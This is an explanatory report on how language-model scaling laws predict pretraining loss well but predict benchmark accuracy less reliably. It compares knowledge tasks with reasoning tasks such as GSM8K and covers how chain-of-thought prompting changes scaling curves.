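# How language-model performance scales on reasoning and chain-of-thought tasks compared with simple benchmarks

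## What is a scaling law, and what does it predict?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used to train it. Developers rely on these formulas because a very large model usually costs too much to train more than once. They first train a series of small models, called a scaling ladder, using the same recipe, then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they intend to build. The curve predicts training loss very closely, but scores on reasoning tests have proved much harder to predict, partly because of how researchers measure the two.

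### Loss, parameters and compute

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to make each token that actually comes next slightly more probable.

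The pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over text held out from training. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were always one in seven, the loss would be 1.95, and if it were always one, the loss would be zero.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOPs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about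 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Multiplying one of these by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor; doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied it by 0.95. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

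The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is the one most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could reasonably follow "She opened the", and even a perfect model can only spread its probability among them. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

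The published Chinchilla constants were slightly wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found this after recovering 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

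The correction matters for planning because it lowers the implied best ratio of training tokens to parameters from about 70 to about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

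As an invented example, suppose E is 1.80, a model's loss is 2.20, and the removable part, 0.40, falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable part by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, to 0.28, which leaves a total loss of 2.08. Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent 0.05, but their formula has no E, so their exponent describes the whole loss. The removable part alone falls faster, and the corrected constants imply an exponent of about 0.18 for it when a developer splits compute well between model size and data. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

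Such forecasts can be very accurate. Delphi is a scaling ladder of openly released models, ranging from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. On the model card for one of the smaller models, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the developers report that they registered a prediction of the largest model's final loss in advance and came within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run.

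### Knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their theory by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on the same compute budget as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Nobody could have predicted from the formula that a 0.03 difference in loss would come with a gain of nearly eight points rather than two or twenty.

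MMLU is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks are knowledge tasks, which a model answers mainly by recalling facts. TriviaQA is a standard example, with questions in the style of "Which planet does the moon Titan orbit?" Working through such a question step by step adds little, because the answer depends on whether the fact is stored in the model's parameters.

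A reasoning task takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before. The usual example is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues commissioned the problems from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. Getting the answer, 72, requires first working out that she sold 24 in May, so a mistake in that step makes the final answer wrong.

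A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. In another GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A model could answer just "6", or it could first write out the steps "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6". The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including its own working, so later steps can draw on earlier ones. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

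The line between the two kinds of task is blurred. The problem about Beth's cookies requires a fact (a dozen is twelve) as well as arithmetic, and MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), was designed to test both extensive world knowledge and expert-level problem solving. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared direct answers with chains of thought on MMLU. They traced as much as 95% of the gain from chains of thought to questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Written steps made almost no difference on the other questions.

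Comparing how knowledge and reasoning scale requires sorting the questions first, and the sorting affects the result. To measure knowledge, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, kept only the parts of MMLU that require prior knowledge of a subject. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which they found too hard to define.

A model's score also depends on its stage of training. A base model has only been pretrained to continue text, so testers usually have to show it a few solved examples before it will answer in the right form. A post-trained model has had further training, for instance on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* reports that reinforcement learning raised the largest Delphi base model's average reward on hard competition mathematics from about 4% to 29%. Those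 figures come from the training problems, so they probably overstate the model's ability somewhat, but they still show that pretraining compute alone doesn't determine a reasoning score.

### Why accuracy behaves differently from loss

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, has a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 26% is almost no evidence of ability. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales multiple-choice scores so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%. On that scale, Chinchilla's 67.6% on MMLU becomes about 57%. The ceiling can lie below 100% because some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K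 problems have errors that serious.

The scoring rule then turns probabilities into right or wrong answers. For multiple choice, testers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each option and take the most probable, or they can print all the options and take the most probable letter. The two formats give different curves. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first shows progress even in small models, while models can pick the right letter only at several billion parameters.

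Exact match, the rule for GSM8K and TriviaQA, compares the final answer with the answer key. A solution that goes wrong only in the last step therefore gets the same score as one that is wrong throughout. Pass@k, common for programming problems, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it passes 10% of the time at k = 1 and about 65% at k = 10, so a pass@k score can't be interpreted without knowing k.

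These scoring rules discard information. Suppose that a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10, a larger model gives it 0.20 and a still larger one 0.30, while the strongest wrong option stays at 0.25. The probability of the right answer rises steadily, but only the largest model is marked correct. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces how such scores are calculated, starting with the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer to a single question. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer among everything it could have written. Later steps compare the answer with the other options, so the score also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong ones. On the Delphi ladder, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs even where the underlying probabilities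 improve smoothly. Researchers use the term "emergence" for a score that stays flat like this and then rises quickly.

### The two-step forecast

If the probabilities improve smoothly and the scores don't, it makes sense to forecast the probabilities first. This is the idea of the two-step forecast, which Bhagia and colleagues set out most clearly. Their first step predicts what they call task loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers on one benchmark, divided by the answers' length in bytes. They use the same formula as for pretraining loss, with new constants for each benchmark. The second step turns task loss into accuracy through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

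accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the accuracy floor, a is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). As an invented example, a four-option test might have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, L₀ = 0.6 and k = −10. Reducing the task loss from 1.2 to 0.9 would then raise accuracy from 25.2% to 28.6%, and reducing it from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise accuracy to 62.5%.

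Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps on 16 small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Together, these used about 1% as much compute as the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions for the target models were within two points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and the average error was about four points. Predicting accuracy from size and data in a single step gave average errors above 30 points. The small models provided almost no data for the upper part of the curve, so the researchers added an artificial point at zero loss and perfect accuracy to constrain it.

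Meta's engineers had used a similar method for a flagship model, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They fitted the first step on models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs and added older, larger models from the Llama 2 family for the second. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, they predicted a score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, that was only slightly too low. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted 17 tasks separately and combined them. It predicted an overall score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, which scored 0.387.

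Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors in the first step of this method compound in the second, and that a law fitted directly to accuracy extrapolates better. They also point out that the intermediate quantity is easy to choose for ranked multiple choice but much harder for tests where the model writes its own answer, such as GSM8K.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems have reached a ceiling where their scores no longer tell them apart. Leading models saturated GSM8K in this sense long ago, so *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests its post-trained models on harder material, the AIME mathematics competition and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It keeps GSM8K for the Delphi base models because small base models still fail it. The Delphi models' scores stay within the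 noise until 10^22 FLOPs, and the largest model, at 10^23, reaches 25.9%.

A small model can do well on a reasoning benchmark if it is trained for that kind of problem. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after further training on synthetic problems of the same type, and passed 80% when a second model picked the best of its attempts. The general-purpose base models in a ladder don't get this training. Most of them score close to zero, so the second step of the forecast has almost no curve to fit.

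## Do power laws fit knowledge tasks better than reasoning tasks?

The evidence only partly supports the claim that power laws fit knowledge tasks better than reasoning tasks. In one of the largest tests, twelve benchmarks followed the same simple formula, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, deviated most from its forecast. But scores on programming problems, which also take several steps, were about as predictable as scores on trivia questions. Some very simple multiple-choice tests scale erratically. The scoring rule, the training text and the range of models all affect how regular a curve looks, and they often differ between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

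### Gopher and BIG-bench

The claim goes back to *Scaling Language Models* by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021). They trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. They compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher, in relative terms, on 79 tasks, up to 25% higher on 57, and no better on the remaining 16.

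The gains were large in medicine, science and the humanities, and small in mathematics, logic and common sense. On some tests, including abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Similarly, in their fact-checking tests, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at telling false claims from those the evidence didn't settle. This suggested that larger models knew more facts but didn't understand misinformation any better.

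This comparison can't show the shape of a curve because Gopher is about 40 times larger than the next-largest model, which had 7.1 billion parameters. On RACE-h, a high-school reading exam where guessing earns about 25%, models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, and Gopher scored 71.6%. That jump looks as abrupt as any on the mathematics tasks, yet reading comprehension was one of the areas where scale helped most.

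Relative improvement also favours tasks on which the small models did badly. A rise from 20% to 40% counts as a gain of 100%, but a rise from 60% to 80% counts as only 33%. Rae and colleagues attribute the modest gains in common sense largely to the smaller models' strong scores. Their models also chose from given answers without writing out any reasoning. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, about 42 tokens per parameter for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and about one for Gopher. If a skill depends more on data than on model size, this design would make scale appear to hardly help.

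A year later, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) presented BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors, and covered enough models to examine the scaling curves themselves. It scored each task for "linearity", defined as "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale" (quoted in Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*). It also scored each task for "breakthroughness", which is high when models learn the task only above some critical size.

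Both scores take the difference between the best and worst results, made negative if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst, and divide it by the typical change in result from one model size to the next. Linearity uses the square root of the mean squared change, which a single large jump increases. Breakthroughness uses the square root of the median squared change, which a single jump barely affects.

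If five models of increasing size score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the total gain is 40 and every step is 10, so linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. If the models score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 instead, the total gain is the same, but linearity falls to about 2.2 and breakthroughness rises to 40. The result depends on which models the testers happen to have. Without the middle three models, the two series would be identical, with scores of 10 and 50.

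*Beyond the Imitation Game* linked these shapes to the kind of task. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the BIG-bench authors, summarizes the finding: tasks that draw heavily on knowledge or memorization improved gradually, while tasks with several steps or components, and tasks with brittle metrics (scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer), improved suddenly. The sudden improvement could therefore come from the structure of the task or from the scoring. The two tend to occur together, because testers usually mark multi-step problems on the final answer alone. A later section covers the long-running dispute over how much of the suddenness comes from the scoring.

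The examples that Ye and colleagues mention fit the pattern reasonably well. Tasks with high linearity included `qa_wikidata`, a set of factual questions, and `linguistic_mappings`, which is about grammar more than facts. Tasks with high breakthroughness included `modified_arithmetic`, which requires doing sums under an altered rule.

A sudden rise in scores can still be predictable. Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The network explained about 95% of the variation in results not used in training. The figure was 94% for tasks that other researchers had labelled emergent, and `modified_arithmetic` was among the five easiest tasks to predict.

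However, the network's training data usually included a jump on the same task in another model family, or in the same model with a different prompt, an advantage that the developer of a new model lacks. When Ye and colleagues withheld whole families and whole tasks together, the share of variation explained fell to 86%. The network also sometimes predicted jumps that did not occur.

### Why knowledge might scale smoothly

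Memorizing facts is a good candidate for regular scaling, because a model can learn one fact without learning the others. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this scaling by training models on invented biographies. They chose the details, such as birth dates and employers, at random, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth month, for example, carries about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12), and a model can only get it right reliably by memorizing it.

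Across a wide range of sizes, models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, and doubling the parameters doubles the capacity. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about one bit per parameter.

This law concerns stored facts and doesn't predict a model's score on TriviaQA. Paris appears in ordinary text far more often than most villages do, so a model learns some facts long before others. If a test mixes well-known and obscure facts, each increase in model size should add a few correct answers. Accuracy would then rise gradually, though the exact shape of the curve would depend on the mix of questions.

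Real benchmarks offer only indirect evidence here. The model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores well on four of its eight benchmarks, but all eight were ranked multiple choice, so they didn't include written-reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. The results show that some multiple-choice scores are more predictable than others, but not whether written-reasoning scores are harder to predict.

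Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average error over many tasks instead of each task's own error. They found that the average follows a simple curve in the pretraining loss L:

average error = b + a·e^(cL)

Here a, b and c are fitted constants. The results lie close to a straight line when plotted against the exponential term, so the trend is easy to extend.

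Averaging makes almost any set of tasks look more regular, so a regular average is weak evidence about any one skill. If 16 forecasts are each off by about 4 points and their errors are independent, the forecast of the average is off by only about 1 point. Averaging can also hide a jump, since a task that suddenly gains 40 points moves the average of 20 tasks by only 2. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* describes earlier work in which total benchmark performance was predictable but single tasks were noisy.

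### One formula for twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained all their models with one recipe and fitted the same formula to results on knowledge, reasoning and programming tasks. Their 130 runs went up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% general web pages, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics problems with worked solutions.

The formula skips the loss altogether and goes straight from training compute to accuracy:

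−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The left-hand side measures how far the model is from a perfect score, and is 2.30 at 10% accuracy, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor always divides the left-hand side by another fixed factor, so the left-hand side follows a power law even though accuracy doesn't.

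If α is 0.2 on a hypothetical benchmark and a model scores 10%, using 100 times the compute divides the left-hand side by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. It falls from 2.30 to 0.92, which corresponds to an accuracy of 40%. Another 100 times the compute brings it to 0.36, or 69%. A model with a hundredth of the original compute would score about 0.3%. The accuracy curve is therefore S-shaped, and a score can stay near zero over a wide range of compute while following the law exactly.

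Krajewski and colleagues chose this form because it fitted the data, and they offer no theory of why it should. A plain power law for accuracy can't curve upwards and then level off, as the scores on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy did. A more flexible formula with six constants did slightly worse on larger models, with an average error of 2.5 points compared with 2.0 for the two-constant law.

For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They measured the chance score by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, rather than assuming it was one divided by the number of options. On HellaSwag this gave 25.2%.

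To test the law, they fitted its constants on models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, at about 20 tokens per parameter, excluding any run that scored less than five points above chance. They then predicted the scores of larger models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average error in percentage points and as a share of the true score. The last column comes from a second version of the law, which includes an estimated ceiling below 100% where the data suggest one.

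| Benchmark | What the model does | Miss (points) | Miss (% of score) | Miss with fitted ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Picks answers to science questions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Picks answers to harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | Works out whom or what a sentence refers to | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PIQA | Picks the sensible way to do a practical task | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
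| ARC-Easy | Picks answers to easier science questions | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| LAMBADA | Supplies the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Picks the likeliest continuation of a scene | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval | Writes short programs | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | Writes answers to trivia questions | 2.6 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| WebQuestions | Writes answers to factual questions | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
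| GSM8K | Solves word problems | 5.6 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| LBPP | Writes harder programs | 1.5 | 13.4 | 0.7 |

The table gives mixed evidence that reasoning is harder to forecast. GSM8K has the largest miss in points, about twice TriviaQA's and eleven times SciQ's. But HellaSwag, which requires no written working, has the second largest, at 3.0 points. HumanEval's miss is only 1.7 points, smaller than TriviaQA's, even though programming surely involves several dependent steps.

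A ceiling below 100% explains most of the miss on HellaSwag. Some of its questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, and the miss drops to 0.8 points once the formula allows for a maximum of 91%. For GSM8K, the fitted ceiling stays at 100% and the miss, under a slightly different fitting procedure, rises to 6.4 points, which leaves it further from the other benchmarks than before. The fitted ceilings call for some caution, since the one for WebQuestions is 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be right.

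As a share of the score, the misses divide more neatly by answer format than by subject. They are above 5% on all five benchmarks where the model composes its own answer, and below 4% on the seven where it picks an option or supplies one word. This is partly because some scores are low. The larger models score only around 11% on LBPP, so a miss of 1.5 points is a large share of the total. Even so, comparing GSM8K with a multiple-choice knowledge test changes both the subject and the answer format. TriviaQA and WebQuestions are fairer comparisons because the model also composes its answers there. GSM8K's miss is larger than theirs, but not by nearly as much.

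Much of the remaining difference comes from the steepness of the curve. The column headings in the published table of constants appear to be wrong, but the numbers reproduce the reported scores if α is about 0.37 for GSM8K and 0.21 for TriviaQA. At those values, raising the score from 10% to 50% takes about 25 times the compute on GSM8K and more than 300 times on TriviaQA. GSM8K has the steepest curve of the twelve, and on a steep curve a small error in predicting where the rise happens produces a large error in the predicted score.

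Dividing each miss by the slope of its curve gives a rough estimate of how far the forecast was off in compute. On GSM8K, the models scored as if they had about 1.6 times more or less compute than they did. The figure is about 1.4 for TriviaQA, 1.3 for SciQ and HumanEval, and 1.8 for HellaSwag without a ceiling. By this measure, GSM8K is still among the harder benchmarks to predict, but the elevenfold gap between it and SciQ almost disappears. The forecast of the GSM8K score itself is still off by five or six points.

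The exams within MMLU can be compared without differences in answer format. Krajewski and colleagues checked how well each exam's score predicts the overall MMLU score across their models. Sociology and high-school psychology scores explained about 99% of the variation in the overall score. Abstract algebra explained 52%, formal logic 50% and college physics 44%, which fits the claim. But elementary mathematics explained 90%, and "global facts", as pure a test of recall as any in MMLU, explained only 24%. Some of these exams have only about a hundred questions, so chance strongly affects their scores.

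These results all depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, an older collection of general web text, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance. The law still fitted the eight benchmarks where scores rose well above chance. GSM8K has a smooth curve in their main experiment at least partly because a tenth of the training text was mathematics. Their larger models averaged more than 50% on GSM8K with under 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, while the largest Delphi model reached 25.9% with 10^23.

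The researchers also fitted a version that separates model size N from training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula but without the irreducible term, and it covers models trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by an average of 1.8 points. Another version, which covers repeated attempts at programming problems, belongs in the later discussion of thinking time.

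The direct law's prediction of the average score on ten of the benchmarks was off by 1.2 points. That average excludes GSM8K, the benchmark that was hardest to predict.

### Forty-six tasks, eighteen smooth curves

A much less encouraging result came out a few months earlier. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 separate tasks behind the work of Gadre and colleagues. They plotted each task's score against the loss and asked whether the points fell near a straight line after the exponential transformation. For 18 tasks, or 39%, they did. The other 28 fell into five groups:

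- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for instance falling and then recovering.
- **Noisy:** the score improves overall, but with too much scatter to extend the line.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then climbs, so an S-shaped curve fits better than a line.

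Only the last of these is emergence in the usual sense, and more steps in a task wouldn't obviously cause the other problems.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve, not by what they test, so the 39% doesn't compare knowledge tasks with reasoning tasks. But their examples do show that performance can scale irregularly even on a test much simpler than multi-step mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy went up and down as the loss improved.

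The same task can also change groups when another team tests it. Lourie and colleagues compared the results from Gadre and colleagues with those from DataDecide, a separate set of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the Gadre results but followed a clean line in the DataDecide results. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed a trend in the Gadre results but none in the DataDecide results. MMLU improved in both, but the curves differed in noise and shape.

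Some of the reasons are mundane. The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend on BoolQ. The two teams used different testing software, with different prompts and, for CommonsenseQA, a different number of answer options, which changes the score expected from guessing. One version of the software had wrong answers in its key for Social IQa, a test about social situations. A faulty key can make an improving model appear to get worse, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis.

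The text used to measure loss matters too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code.

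RedPajama includes a lot of source code, which probably explains the difference. A model trained on code will have a low loss on code whether or not it's good at conversation. This hardly affects forecasts within one training recipe, but it matters a great deal when such curves are used to choose a training dataset.

### How both results can be right

Krajewski and colleagues find that scores are predictable, while Lourie and colleagues find that most aren't. Some of this apparent disagreement is about what counts as success. Lourie and colleagues count a flat stretch followed by a climb as a failure because it isn't a straight line. The Apple formula produces exactly that shape, so Krajewski and colleagues could count the same curve as a good fit.

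They also looked at different ranges. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored close to chance, where noise distorts the fit most. A task may show no trend in a set of weak models because they all score in that range. The researchers acknowledge a drawback of this choice, which is that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute. That threshold differs from task to task, and fits below it are fragile. Forecasting from models that are still at chance is a separate problem with its own methods.

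Extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is also fairly modest. Llama 3's developers extended the first step of their forecast by a factor of 3,800. A small error in α affects the forecast more as the extrapolation gets longer. In the invented example, an α of 0.22 instead of 0.20 would change the forecast from 40% to about 43% after 100 times the compute, and from 69% to about 74% after 10,000 times. Errors of a few points at 6.7 times the compute are therefore weak evidence of how large the errors would be at a thousand times.

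Most importantly, the Apple team trained its models by a single recipe. The models shared an architecture and, in the main experiment, a mixture of text, and they were all tested in the same format. Lourie and colleagues brought together models trained on several collections of text and compared two teams' testing methods. Their result is a reason not to rely on a curve fitted to someone else's models, while the Apple result shows what a developer can expect from a carefully controlled series of models of increasing size. Neither paper shows that power laws fit reasoning tasks poorly in general. GSM8K is the only mathematics benchmark among the twelve, and its steep curve alone is not enough evidence for a general rule.

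Poor tuning may account for some of the irregularity in small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many combinations of settings. The scaling law for loss was invisible with 4 combinations per size, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

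Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If the smallest models in a scaling series are badly tuned, the errors will therefore be concentrated at the small end, where they can change the slope of the whole fitted curve. Any forecast of benchmark scores based on that curve will also be affected.

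The same paper is more cautious about benchmarks than about loss, and still describes benchmark behaviour as often unpredictable. It relies instead on a weaker regularity, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025: models trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, even when they differ in size or architecture. A developer can therefore choose between two designs by comparing their losses, but cannot predict what either will score on GSM8K.

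## How does writing out the steps change the scaling curve?

Writing out the steps makes scores on multi-step problems rise much faster with model size, if the model can write usable steps. In 2022, Google researchers tested PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K. It solved 18% of the problems by answering directly and 57% with a chain of thought. Much smaller models gained nothing or did worse. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters can reason step by step if they train on worked solutions, although these results suggested that about 100 billion were needed. Written steps are usually thought to help because a language model can do only a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it produces, so writing more tokens lets it do more work.

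### The 100-billion-parameter threshold

The PaLM result comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers changed only the prompt, with no further training. A standard prompt contained a few example problems with their final answers, followed by the new problem. A chain-of-thought prompt also included the working for each example. The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five mathematics benchmarks.

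"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested GPT-3 at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LaMDA at five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion, and PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion. It also tested UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, and Codex, a model for writing computer code. Writing out the steps clearly improved scores only at around 100 billion parameters, and it lowered the scores of most models below 10 billion. The small models wrote fluent but illogical text and often didn't reach a final answer.

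The gain was also larger on problems that took more steps. On GSM8K, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores. On a set of word problems that need only one operation, the change was negative or very small. Many multi-step tasks had flat scaling curves when models answered directly and steep ones when they wrote out the steps. One such task is to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". After seeing examples with two-word names, the larger models could also handle some names of three or four words if they wrote out the steps, but not if they answered directly.

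Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what the smaller models lacked. It had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted the length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. The larger model corrected a substantial share of every type of error. This suggests that much of the gain from scale came from better reading and more knowledge at each step, rather than from a separate reasoning skill.

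*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) counts a prompting technique as emergent if it doesn't help until models reach a certain size, and chain-of-thought prompting fitted that definition. But the experiments located the threshold only roughly, because UL2 was the only model of known size between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Scores also depended on how the examples in the prompt were worded. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, one researcher's examples produced a score of 99.6% and another's 71.4%.

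### Smaller models that reason in steps

Evidence from 2021 already counted against a fixed threshold. Written steps roughly quadrupled the GSM8K score of a 6-billion-parameter model that Cobbe and colleagues trained on worked solutions, even though the model was well below the size at which prompting began to help. Training worked at this smaller size because thousands of worked solutions can teach a model new behavior, whereas a prompt with eight examples can only elicit behavior the model has already learned.

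Later small models scored much higher. The small model in *TinyGSM* beat PaLM, which has about 400 times as many parameters, but it was trained on problems similar to those in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons in general.

Krajewski and colleagues provide better evidence, because their models had only general pretraining. Models with at most 17 billion parameters learned to solve GSM8K problems, but only when their pretraining text included worked mathematics.

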